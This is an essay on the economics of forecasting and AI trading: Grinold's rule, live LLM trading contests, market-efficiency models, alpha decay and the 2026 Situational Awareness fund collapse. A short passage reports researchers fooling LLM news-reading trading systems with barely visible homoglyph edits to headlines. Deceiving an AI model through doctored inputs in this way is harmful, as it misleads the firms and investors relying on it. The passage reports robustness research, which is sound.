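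A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose a shop owner asks how likely the shop is to close within a year if it cuts its prices. Shops in trouble cut prices more often than healthy ones, so the right answer may be "quite likely" even though a price cut would help this shop. The owner needs a causal forecast, which compares the same shop with and without the cut, but nobody ever observes both. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI on a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Success there would be encouraging, though a real economy lacks the game's fixed rules.

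Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and machine forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because the usual method of starting from historical rates works poorly there. Anyone hoping to gain power from a new technology would have to make forecasts in a field like this.

### Small edges and many bets

A small advantage in accuracy can be worth more than a large one if the analyst can use it often enough. Grinold expressed this as a formula in 1989, which Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, explains and revises:

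IR = IC × √BR

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between an investor's forecasts and the results. Breadth (BR) is the number of independent bets the investor makes in a year. The information ratio (IR) is the investor's return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, divided by the risk taken to earn it.

The square root appears because good and bad luck partly cancel out across bets. Suppose luck typically moves the result of each bet by 1 unit. A trader with a correlation of 0.05 expects to gain 0.05 units per bet, or 50 units from 1,000 bets. Luck typically moves the total by only √1,000, or about 32 units, so her information ratio is 50 divided by 32, or about 1.6. A chief executive who makes four big decisions a year with a correlation of 0.3 expects to gain 1.2 units. Luck typically moves his total by √4, or 2 units, so his ratio is 0.6.

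If forecasts and results follow bell curves, the trader predicts the right direction about 51.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and the chief executive about 60%. Yet if their yearly totals also follow bell curves, she comes out ahead in about 94% of years and he in about 73%. With one decision a year instead of four, he would be right about 60% of the time. To match her with four decisions a year, he would need a correlation of about 0.6 between forecasts and results, according to a version of the formula that also works for large correlations.

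Skill also takes much longer to detect in the chief executive than in the trader. By the usual statistical standard, a result should be about two standard deviations better than luck alone would produce. The trader would typically reach this in a little over a year and a half, and the chief executive in eleven years. A board therefore has good reason to hesitate before trusting an AI strategist, even an excellent one.

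Grinold's rule compares reward with risk and leaves out the size of the reward. One decision to enter a new market may be worth more than a thousand trades, and a company might sensibly pay a great deal to raise its chance of deciding correctly from 50% to 60%. But it would still have a 40% chance of being wrong, and if it had staked everything on the decision, it might not survive the mistake.

The rule assumes that the bets are independent, but a thousand stocks are not a thousand independent bets if they all fall when interest rates rise. Menchero warns that many investors count stocks as though they were independent and so expect too much. He also reproduces a version of the rule by Ding and Martin (2015) in which a shared influence makes the trader's skill vary from one period to the next. If her correlation averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, her ratio with 1,000 stocks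 falls from 1.6 to about 0.85, and it can never exceed 1 however many stocks she adds. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends estimating the ratio this way, as average skill divided by its variability. Restrictions on trading reduce the ratio further. For example, a fund that may not bet against stocks can make only limited use of a forecast that one will fall.

### Machines as traders

Trading ought to suit machines because the horizon can be short, the results are easy to score and there are many bets to make. One backtest, a simulation on past data, gave very strong results. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes how Ed deHaan and colleagues built an "AI analyst" that used 170 variables from public sources, including credit ratings and the tone of companies' earnings calls. They trained it on market data from 1980 to 1990, then let it adjust the portfolios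 of about 3,300 American mutual funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020. It replaced weak holdings with similar but more promising stocks while keeping each fund's level of risk.

The human managers earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst added $17.1 million to the actual returns and beat 93% of the managers. It relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, but combined them in complex ways. *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* treats the $17.1 million as a minimum estimate of what it would have cost managers to find these gains themselves. On this reading, the managers may have acted sensibly, because they would have had to pay for the analysts and technology needed to use the free information.

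Live contests have gone much worse. In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1 in 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63% of its stake. In the next season, eight models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests. Business Standard reports that they lost about a third of their combined capital and that only six of their 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament* (2025) quotes the organiser as saying that one model, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests, which means the other seven had only two profitable results in 28.

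The backtest and the contests tested different kinds of model. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) describes deHaan's analyst as a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, which the researchers retrained every year to predict stock returns. Alpha Arena used general-purpose language models, and in the first season it gave them only numerical market data, which Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, admits they handle poorly. DeHaan's analyst also made small adjustments to thousands of portfolios over thirty years, so a small edge had far more chances to add up.

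Hindsight is a more serious problem when researchers backtest language models. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 was trained on accounts of that month's stock market crash. Forecasting tests have the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, against the superforecasters' 0.111. The developers acknowledged that some of its search results may have contained information from after the forecast date, and their live test of 64 markets was too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. DeHaan's yearly retraining reduces this problem, though researchers who choose variables and methods today may still benefit from hindsight. The simulation also gave one investor a modern tool that its rivals lacked, and much of the advantage would disappear if everyone used it.

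*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) had ten language models trade Chinese stocks in a simulation from January 2024 to April 2026, with identifying information removed to try to stop the models from using their memory. According to Klement on Investing's *AI cannot pick stocks*, half of them beat the market index. Claude Opus 4.7 returned 58.8%, compared with 36.9% for the index, but almost all of its return came from the rise of the market as a whole and from favouring types of stock that happened to do well. Its choice of particular stocks added 0.2 percentage points, while the other nine models' choices reduced their returns, by up to 77.8 points. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a later benchmark that also aims to exclude knowledge of the future, concludes that the models earn returns from exposure to the market (beta), not returns beyond that (alpha).

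Costs and overtrading explain part of the live losses. Nof1 found that models in the first season often took quick, tiny gains that fees erased. In one stock contest, Grok made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. If each trade cost $1, Qwen would pay $1,418, or 14% of its $10,000, while Grok would pay less than 2%. More bets help only if the expected gain on each exceeds its cost, and the simple form of Grinold's rule leaves out that cost.

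Two weeks is also a very short test. Even the trader with an information ratio of 1.6 would fall behind her benchmark in about 38% of two-week periods. The 32 results are not independent, because the same eight models traded the same kind of stocks over the same short period. In the first season, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money at one point but finished with gains of 22% and 5%. Good results may also be luck. Business Standard cites the blog Flat Circle's survey of 11 trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. If six models traded independently and each had an even chance of making a profit by luck, at least one would do so 98% of the time.

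Language models do better on the narrower task of predicting company earnings. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha has ten models make these predictions using company filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches. For the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time, the best result so far. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the same answer every time would have been right. A correct forecast also brings no profit if the share price already reflects it. Still, the task is short and easy to score, and the firm's head says the models tend to improve with each release, as Barak and Edelman would expect.

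The Alpha Arena results date from late 2025, and there seem to be no published live trading results yet for any model released since September 2026. Public contests may also miss the best systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has found no AI trading bot with a lasting edge. But he expects when one works, its owners will keep quiet, because they will make more money by trading on the edge than by publicising it.

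## Competition and the falling price of analysis

Secrecy only partly protects a trading edge, because the owner has to trade to profit from it and her trades move the price. The analyst who bought the one-dollar contract pushed its price from $0.50 to $0.70, and anyone could then read her estimate from the price for free. If traders can get analysis this way, it is unclear why anyone would pay for it.

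### Why some reward remains

The economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices must leave out some information, and that this information must be worth enough to pay for the research that finds it. Suppose research on a share costs $1,000, and the share price reflects everything the research finds. A trader who skips the research then does just as well and saves $1,000, so everyone skips it. But then the price reflects none of what the research would find, and it pays somebody to do it. The market therefore cannot settle in either position.

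In the model, the price reveals only part of what researchers know because the supply of the share varies at random, as it would if some owners had to sell to pay a tax bill. A high price may mean that researchers have found good news or only that few shares are for sale, and traders who did no research cannot tell which. All traders start out identical, and each can pay a fixed cost to do the research. They switch between doing and skipping it until both choices leave them equally well off. As more traders do the research, each one's advantage shrinks because the price reveals more of what they know and there are fewer uninformed traders for each of them to profit from.

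The model's equations reduce to a short formula for what prices leave out:

1 − R = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

R is the share of the researchers' findings that the price reveals (strictly, the squared correlation between the two). The cost of research is c, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. n is the ratio of the variation in the stock's payoff that research can predict to the variation it can't. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves out about 10.5% of the findings. If the cost of research halves, the price leaves out 5.1%. The formula holds as long as some traders pay for research and others don't.

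The amount of random trading does not appear in the formula. More random trading at first makes it harder to infer researchers' findings from the price, but the larger profits then attract more researchers, until the price reveals as much as it did before. So even in a market full of careless traders, each analyst does not keep earning more than her research costs.

Cheap machine analysis probably won't make its users rich once their competitors have it too. Suppose research costs every firm $100,000 a year, and each firm that does it earns just enough from it to cover that cost. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000 for everybody, more firms will do the research until each earns about $10,000 from it. If only one firm has the cheap method, the others must still earn $100,000 to cover their costs, so that firm makes a profit of $90,000 a year until they copy it. Such a lead may not last long, since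 one person working alone spent only a couple of thousand dollars building the AI system that won Metaculus's forecasting cup.

Better analysis has a less predictable effect than cheaper analysis. It makes research more valuable, but it also makes the price reveal more of what the researchers found, which helps traders who skip the research. Grossman and Stiglitz show that as the researchers' information approaches perfection, the share of traders who pay for it falls towards zero. Well-informed traders are confident enough to trade heavily on small differences between price and value, and this trading reveals their findings. The result depends on the assumption that traders ignore their own effect on the price. A single very well-informed trader could buy slowly to hide what it knows, and would presumably keep more of the gain.

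Traders can profit only if someone disagrees with them. In the model, if research becomes so cheap that all traders do it, trading stops because they all reach the same conclusion and nobody wants to take the other side of a trade.

### How much money an edge can use

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models the limits on how much a very good analyst can gain by trading with more money. In the model, fund managers differ in skill, but they all face costs that rise faster than the size of their funds. A manager with more money has to make larger trades, which move prices against her, or spread her research over more investments.

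Suppose a fund earns an alpha of 5% on its first dollar, and its average alpha falls by 0.1 percentage points for every $1 billion invested. A fund with a more skilled manager starts at 10% and loses alpha at the same rate.

| Money invested | Average alpha, starting at 5% | Yearly profit | Average alpha, starting at 10% | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 4% | $400 million | 9% | $900 million |
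| $25 billion | 2.5% | $625 million | 7.5% | $1.875 billion |
| $50 billion | 0% | $0 | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| $100 billion | −5% | −$5 billion | 0% | $0 |

The less skilled manager makes the most profit with $25 billion. That is her capacity, because each additional dollar costs more in worse prices than it earns. The more skilled manager has twice the skill and a capacity of $50 billion. He earns four times the profit because he makes twice as much per dollar on twice as many dollars. This supports the view that better analysis can be extremely valuable, but neither manager can increase the profit further by raising more money.

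The model also explains why investors in skilled funds may get nothing extra. Investors see good results and send the manager more money until they expect no more from her fund than from an index fund of equal risk. If the less skilled manager charges a 1% fee, her fund grows to $62.5 billion. She actively invests $25 billion and puts the other $37.5 billion in the index. Her $625 million of profit then exactly covers her fees. She keeps the whole gain because skill is scarce and investors' money is plentiful (the next section covers when this holds).

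So a fund's failure to beat the market does not show that its manager lacks skill. Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data in an earlier version of the paper, and the figures were consistent with 80% of active managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. That estimate depends on the model being right, and Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from investment returns. The capacity sums above do not use that part of the model.

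Capacity matters most for premise 4, which says that whoever holds the gain can reinvest it and make it grow. Suppose the less skilled manager trades only with her own money and reinvests everything. Her profit from skill rises with her wealth until she has $25 billion, then stays at $625 million a year, and any money beyond that earns the ordinary market return. The $625 million is 2.5% of a $25 billion fortune but only about 0.6% of a $100 billion one. In the equation dP/dt = rP, her rate of growth r falls as her wealth P rises, so skill stops producing exponential growth. Starting with $10 million and counting only the profit from her skill, she would take about 170 years to reach $25 billion, so a skilled trader without a fortune wants to manage other people's money.

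The best-known real case is Medallion, a fund run by the American trading firm Renaissance Technologies. By most accounts, Renaissance has closed Medallion to outside investors, limits its size and pays out its profits. These choices make sense if its strategies work only with a limited amount of money. A fund that started with $1 billion and reinvested all its profits at 40% a year would have about $24 trillion after thirty years, and no trader has made close to that much.

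Capacity might be small compared with the skill involved because even a skilled investor may gain little on each trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, quote Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, as saying of quantitative investing, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time", which he said was enough to make billions. If wins and losses are the same size, being right that often gains an average of 1.5 cents per dollar at stake. By Grinold's rule, 10,000 independent bets a year with this edge would give an information ratio of about 1.5. But if larger trades worsened the price by 1.5 cents per dollar, the whole gain would disappear.

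A trader can get around the limit by finding more strategies. Ten unrelated strategies like the less skilled manager's could together earn $6.25 billion a year. A machine that found profitable strategies faster than it used up old ones could keep increasing its earnings for a long time, provided rivals were not finding the same strategies.

### When rivals buy the same tools

A machine that analyzes information is worth less when rivals have similar ones. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, studies this in a model where all investors can read the same public records but some have AI that finds more in them. Each investor also has a private clue. For example, one investor might visit a supplier and discover unexpectedly strong orders, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in published reports. Both can make money, but only the supplier visit uncovers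 a fact that was not in the public record.

Better public analysis makes investors rely less on their private clues. In the simplest version of the model, an investor changes her position in response to a clue by β/(γv), where β is how much the clue changes her forecast, v is her remaining uncertainty and γ is her caution about risk. If AI already predicts a company's sales well, a private clue, such as a supplier's orders, changes her forecast less, so β falls. She also becomes more certain, so v falls, which encourages her to trade more. Shimao proves that the fall in β outweighs the fall in v when the clue is about whatever drives the payoff. For example, if γ is 1 and better AI cuts β from 0.5 to 0.33 and v from 1.5 to 1.33, her response falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

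Prices then contain less private information, though they contain more of the AI's analysis. In one calculated example, the precision with which prices reveal private news falls about 16%, from 2.47 before the advanced AI arrives to 2.07 after investors retrain their systems. An investor with weak tools still learns more from the price than before, because it reflects conclusions she could not have reached herself. She therefore has less reason to buy better tools.

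Shimao tested these effects in two kinds of artificial market. In one, he calculated prices from equations. In the other, neural networks learned to forecast from the market's history and then traded.

| As advanced AI spreads | Calculated market | Neural-network market |
|---|---|---|
| What the price tells an investor with weak tools | Up 36% | Up 12.4% |
| What the price tells an investor with strong tools | Down 13% | Down 6.8% |
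| Benefit of upgrading from weak to strong tools | Down 56% | Down 44% |

The sizes of the changes are not directly comparable between the two markets, because what investors learn from prices is measured as information in the calculated market and as improvement in their forecasts in the neural market. In both markets, an investor still gains by upgrading after rivals have, but gains about twice as much by upgrading early.

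The 44% is an average from three training runs, in which Shimao varied adoption within a group making up 55% of the market. The networks retrained six times, and some of their settings kept drifting when they received fresh data, so the market might settle at a different figure. The model also fixes the quality of everyone's private clues. Real investors who found that public analysis no longer paid might visit more suppliers, and real prices might then reveal more private information than the model's do.

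His evidence from outside the simulations supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Adding current market data, such as the share price, to forecasts of American companies' earnings reduced a simple statistical model's error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. In 50 other cases, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did in response to the same private estimate. Both results fit the idea that better analysis replaces other information, but they do not show what happens to trading profits when rivals adopt AI.

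*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models how long a profitable pattern, called a signal, lasts. In the model, AI systems trained on similar data find the same signals, and their combined trading erodes them. The systems then retrain on prices that their own trades have corrected, so they underestimate how strong the pattern originally was. Firms keep spending on better AI to avoid falling behind, but in the extreme case where everyone uses it, their gains only cover its cost.

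The model's central formula gives the time a signal takes to lose half its excess return:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

The signal fades at rate θ without AI traders, and AI traders add δ to that rate. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. They put the current half-life at 18 months.

Meng and Chen take the 18 months from the recent decay of trading signals, rather than predicting it, and work backwards to find the value of δ that produces it, about 0.027 a month. The model shows that AI could have caused the faster decay, but other changes in the market, such as the growth of index funds, could have caused it too.

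The evidence that investors' portfolios are becoming more alike has a similar weakness. The 42% increase in similarity comes from a simulation that Meng and Chen adjusted to match the general statistical pattern of American funds' filings. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* wrongly attributes the finding to institutional funds' actual holdings. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity in the simulation rose from 0.21 to 0.30 between 2013 and 2024. It rose by 58% among simulated AI users and by 19% among the others. In real documents, Meng and Chen counted mentions of AI, which became more than fifty times as frequent. All of the 50 largest institutions now mention it, compared with about a quarter in 2016. This shows that AI is popular, or at least widely discussed, but a firm can write about it without buying the same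 shares as its rivals. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they have not established a causal link.

Their paper also claims that each new AI user shortens the life of signals "at an increasing rate", which The Straits Times repeats. The formula implies that each new user shortens it by less than the one before. If δ rises in proportion to the share of investors using AI, and the half-life is 18 months when 70% use it, the first 10% of investors to adopt AI shorten the half-life by about 14 months. Going from 60% to 70% shortens it by only about two. Most of the shortening would therefore happen before late adopters arrive.

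If the 18-month half-life is roughly right, discovering a signal is worth much less than it used to be, whatever caused the change. A signal that earns $1 million in its first month brings in about $84 million over its life if its half-life is 58 months, but about $26 million if its half-life is 18 months. A firm that spends $40 million to find each signal would once have doubled its money and would now lose a third of it. A firm whose AI finds signals for $5 million each would do very well, but only while its rivals still needed $40 million.

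Firms could respond by looking for signals that nobody else has found, but Meng and Chen doubt that this helps much, because every large institution can get the best data, managers feel safer using the same methods as everyone else, and AI can copy a newly published method in days rather than months. The last point is convincing for published research but less so for a method that a firm keeps to itself, since rivals would have to infer it from prices. Some signals also recur. For example, investors sell losing shares at the end of each tax year to reduce their taxes, and index funds must buy shares that are added to their index. These trades keep creating small mispricings, no matter how many traders have exploited earlier ones.

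Similar tools can make their users vulnerable to the same trick. Researchers at the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading systems that used language models to read the news, according to The Straits Times. All ten made money over 14 months, but the researchers could fool every one with barely visible changes to headlines, such as replacing a letter with a nearly identical character. In the worst case, tampering with the news about one stock on one day reduced a system's return by about 18 percentage points. In a real market, a dishonest rival could profit from such mistakes, and the profit would be larger if many firms relied on the same model.

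### Races created by the rules

On some exchanges, a trader can make money from public news that everybody understands equally well. Suppose the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. For an instant, funds that track the index are still on offer at the old price on exchanges elsewhere. Fast trading firms race to buy at that price, and the traders who posted the offers race to cancel them. Analysis barely matters, because everyone knows the price should rise.

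Aquilina and colleagues measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary market data records only successful orders and cancellations, but the exchange's messages also include failed attempts, so they show which firms lost each race. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest British companies, had 537 races a day, and these races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after a competitor's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it first.

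The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. In London, the top three firms won about 55% of races and the top six won 82%. Traders outside the top six posted about 58% of the orders that race winners took, so much of the gain came from slower traders who could not cancel their orders in time. Even a trader with a perfect forecast of a company's profits could lose money this way every day.

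These firms need skilled engineers, microwave links and computers beside the exchange. But being fastest is profitable only because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if every firm saw the news at the same moment and had identical equipment, one message would still arrive first and win. The exchange could instead collect all orders that arrive within a short interval and match them together at a single price. Being a few millionths of a second faster would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete by offering better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs, apart from fees, by 17%. The six firms would keep the skill they have spent years perfecting but lose most of the reward for it.

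### Few rivals and slow imitation

An edge should last longer where fewer people compete for it. Meng and Chen suggest that alpha may survive in private markets, emerging economies and strategies that require deep knowledge of particular institutions. They do not test this, but simple arithmetic shows why the number of able rivals matters.

Suppose a family company is worth $12 million, and its owner will take the best offer above $10 million. An analyst who values it correctly and has no rivals can buy it for just over $10 million and gain nearly $2 million. If a less skilled rival values the company at $11 million, the analyst has to pay slightly more than that, and her gain falls to nearly $1 million. If the rival also values it at $12 million, competition pushes the price up to $12 million and neither gains anything. Her analysis is equally good in all three cases, but her gain depends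 on how good the next-best bidder is. Similarly, a machine that analyses far better than any human would gain little from bidding against an equally good machine.

Rivals also copy better analysis more slowly in most businesses than in trading. A trader reveals something about her conclusions every time she buys, whereas a delivery company that finds a better way to plan its routes does not have to show anyone how it works. If the method saves $1 million a month and rivals take five years to copy it, the company gains $60 million over them, compared with about $230,000 if they take a week. A trader's larger purchases push up the price she pays and cut into her profit, but the delivery company saves more with each van it plans routes for, so better analysis is worth most to a company that already has many vans.

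Rivals may also be slow because they cannot tell whom to copy. It takes much longer to tell whether a chief executive is skilled than whether a trader is, because the executive makes far fewer decisions. A trader's quick results help competitors notice a good method and start looking for it. A machine with better long-range judgement might keep its advantage for much longer, but its owner and potential funders would have to wait years for evidence that the advantage was real.

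## Capital, other assets and who keeps the gain

A trader can be right about what a share is worth and still lose her fund before the price corrects. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Arbitrage here means buying something for less than it is worth and waiting for the price to correct. Most people skilled enough to do this manage other people's money, and their investors, who can't easily follow the reasoning, judge them by results. If an underpriced share falls further, it becomes a better buy, but the fund has made a loss and investors start to withdraw their money.

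In the model, a fund that starts with F and loses L ends up with F − aL, where a is how strongly investors react to losses. Suppose a fund with $100 million loses $10 million. If a is 1, investors leave their money in and the fund has $90 million. If a is 3, they withdraw another $20 million, leaving $70 million. The trader then has the least to invest when the share is cheapest, and she may have to sell, which lowers the price further. If she sees this coming, she will hold some money back from the start, so a wrong price can last a long time even though skilled traders know it is wrong.

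Lenders can do the same damage faster. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own money (its equity), borrows $30 and buys $40 of shares. Its lender lets it hold shares worth up to four times its equity. The shares fall by 15% and then rise by 15%.

| | Shares | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $40.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 |
| After the 15% fall | $34.00 | $30.00 | $4.00 |
| After selling $18 of shares to repay debt | $16.00 | $12.00 | $4.00 |
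| After the 15% rise | $18.40 | $12.00 | $6.40 |
| After the 15% rise, if it had not sold | $39.10 | $30.00 | $9.10 |

After the fall, $4 of equity supports only $16 of shares, so the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral or repayment. The fund sells $18 of shares and misses most of the recovery. With no debt, it would have finished with $9.78. If it has to sell quickly at 10% below the market price, each sale also reduces its equity. It must sell $30 of shares to get back under the limit, and it has $1 of equity left before the recovery begins.

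The lender has good reason to insist, because a further fall of 12% would wipe out the fund's $4 and begin to cost the lender money. The lender also can't tell a correct trader with a temporary loss from a mistaken one.

### Situational Awareness

Something like this happened in July 2026 to the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with no trading experience, had founded it two years earlier and named it after his essay predicting rapid progress in AI. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* describes his thesis that more powerful AI would require enormous spending on chips, memory, data centres and electricity. The fund bought shares in companies that would supply these and shorted software companies such as Adobe, borrowing and selling their shares in the hope of buying them back for less.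 Reuters' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026) reports that the fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026.

In July, investors began to doubt that the spending on AI would pay off. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* describes a later letter in which Aschenbrenner said that the memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell 55% to 65%, while some of the software and outsourcing companies he had bet against rose as much as 50%. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that rival traders worked out what he owned and shorted it, expecting him to have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to provide it, and prices fell further. Sen and Saini (2026) quote him telling investors that this was "essentially similar to a bank run".

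On 30 July, Citadel, a hedge fund firm with about $71 billion under management, bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares at more than 10% below their market value. Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders. The fund kept about $10 billion, roughly half of it a stake in the AI company Anthropic. The fund had lost 67% in a month but was still up about 80% for the year.

Reports differ on how much the fund had borrowed. Roytburg, citing the Journal, reports three to four dollars of debt per dollar of capital, and Financial Express (2026) reports leverage of about four. According to Mint, the fund began July with shares worth 1.6 times its capital and short positions worth another 1.0 times. Mint's lower figure fits the other numbers better. If nobody added or withdrew money, a fund with $10 billion left after a 67% loss had about $30 billion before it. Shares worth 1.6 times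 that would come to $48 billion, close to the peak portfolio of $45 billion that Financial Express reports, whereas four times would come to $120 billion.

Both figures could be right for different days, because leverage rises as losses reduce capital. Suppose the fund had $100 of capital, $160 of shares and $100 of short positions. If its shares fell by 35% and the shorted ones rose by 11%, it would lose $67. Its remaining $104 of shares would then be just over three times its remaining $33 of capital, even though it had borrowed nothing more.

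### The buyer's profit

Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) confirms that Citadel sold the positions at a profit, but Reuters could not establish how much it had made (*With Situational Awareness AI deal, Citadel's Griffin rides to the rescue again*). The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports that Citadel's main fund was roughly flat for July before the deal and finished the month up 5.9%. Within five trading sessions, the data-centre company CoreWeave had risen by 47%, SanDisk by 33% and SK Hynix by 19%. If Citadel bought all $16 billion of the public shares that Situational Awareness had reportedly held, the 10% discount alone was worth $1.6 billion.

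Citadel could profit without knowing whether Aschenbrenner was right about AI, because it could sell most of the risk quickly. It did need to know what his fund owned and how easily it could sell those holdings, and its founder, Ken Griffin, spent a night working this out with his senior staff. Bloomberg's *Citadel Sold More Than 80% Of Situational Awareness Bets* reports that by 21 August Citadel had made nearly 100 large trades, worth more than $4 billion, and had disposed of over 80% of the risk. Reuters' *Ken Griffin's Citadel sheds over $4 billion of Situational Awareness' bets* quotes Griffin as calling this ability to distribute risk "central to our investment thesis".

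In Berk and Green's model, a skilled manager keeps the whole gain because investors' money is plentiful. That describes an ordinary month quite well, but in the last days of July, Aschenbrenner needed billions of dollars almost overnight. One investor told Reuters that only a few firms could have taken on so much risk. Money was then scarcer than opinions about AI, so its owner set the terms.

The fund kept its Anthropic stake partly because it could not borrow against it. Aaron Brown, a columnist and former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, points out that banks do not lend against private shares that are hard to sell, so no bank could force the fund to give them up. The fund was also lucky, because Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of the stake that week and the deal fell through, according to Roytburg.

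Timing also decided which of the fund's investors gained, although they had all paid for the same analysis. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* puts the fund up 88.5% after fees for the year to September, despite the 65% loss in the third quarter. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), £100 grew to £539 by June, then shrank to about £189. But someone who invested £100 at the start of July had only £35 by the end of September.

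Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each. They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and closed at $91.88 on 27 November. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that Aschenbrenner's fund has stopped borrowing and short selling, is taking no new money for now and is looking for a chief risk officer. He expects to short again one day and may borrow again, though less. Days before the date on his investor letter, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* cited a Financial Times report that he was discussing new loans with banks. Aschenbrenner says the fund would still have been down by half or more with better management in July.

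### Why the fund's results do not settle the argument

Brown considers the 439% return a warning. He uses a rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out in 1956. If a portfolio is expected to beat cash by μ a year, and σ is the typical size of its yearly swings, its typical growth is fastest with leverage of μ/σ². Brown generously assumes a μ of 40% and a σ of 50%, which gives leverage of 0.4/0.25, or 1.6. A fund with this leverage would typically grow by 17% in six months and would gain 439% in six months less than once in a century.

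Higher leverage makes enormous gains more likely but the typical result worse. On Brown's assumptions, a fund with leverage of four would typically shrink by about a third a year relative to cash, despite its 40% advantage. With leverage of three, under the usual bell-curve model of returns, the fund has about a 6% chance of gaining 439% in six months, compared with about 1.7% for a fund with the same leverage and no advantage. If one in ten such funds had that advantage and the rest had none, a fund that reported this return would still have a 72% chance of having no advantage.

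Aschenbrenner's fund had more than one good half-year. Financial Express reports a return of 1,551% since the fund began, so the fund must have roughly tripled investors' money before 2026. But nearly all of its positions depended on the same boom. Under Grinold's rule, a dozen shares that rise and fall together count as little more than one bet, and two years of results from one bet are weak evidence of skill.

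July's losses are equally weak evidence that he was wrong. He predicted that companies would spend heavily on AI infrastructure and judged that the suppliers' shares were too cheap. The Decoder notes that the spending is happening, but the shares could still have been too expensive. The rebound doesn't settle the question either. Bloomberg credits Citadel's purchase with helping to start it, so prices may have recovered only because traders no longer feared a forced sale.

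The case is better evidence about financing, especially alongside older cases. Brown recalls that Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, nearly lost control of his fund when his investors revolted. Citadel's two largest funds lost about half their value in 2008 and survived largely because investors could not withdraw their money. Locked-up money and low debt would have helped Aschenbrenner too, but they slow a fund's growth. This tradeoff is a problem for premise 4, that gains grow through reinvestment, because a newcomer with a small fortune has the most reason to borrow and is the least likely to survive a bad month.

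### Owning what the analysis needs

The economist David Teece studied the same problem among inventors in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), asking why the firm that invents something so often earns less from it than an imitator or a supplier. His best-known example is the British company EMI, whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Hospitals that bought scanners also needed training, servicing and repairs, which established medical equipment makers such as General Electric could provide and EMI largely could not. EMI lost its lead in the American market within six years and left the business within eight.

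In Teece's account, who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and who owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from it. If copying is hard, inventors have time to build or rent the assets they lack. Even if copying is easy, they can do well when the missing assets are ordinary, such as warehouse space that many owners offer at the going rate. They do worst when copying is easy and only a few firms own the missing assets. Analysts are often in this position, because a conclusion is easy to repeat and someone else usually has the customers, the data or the licence.

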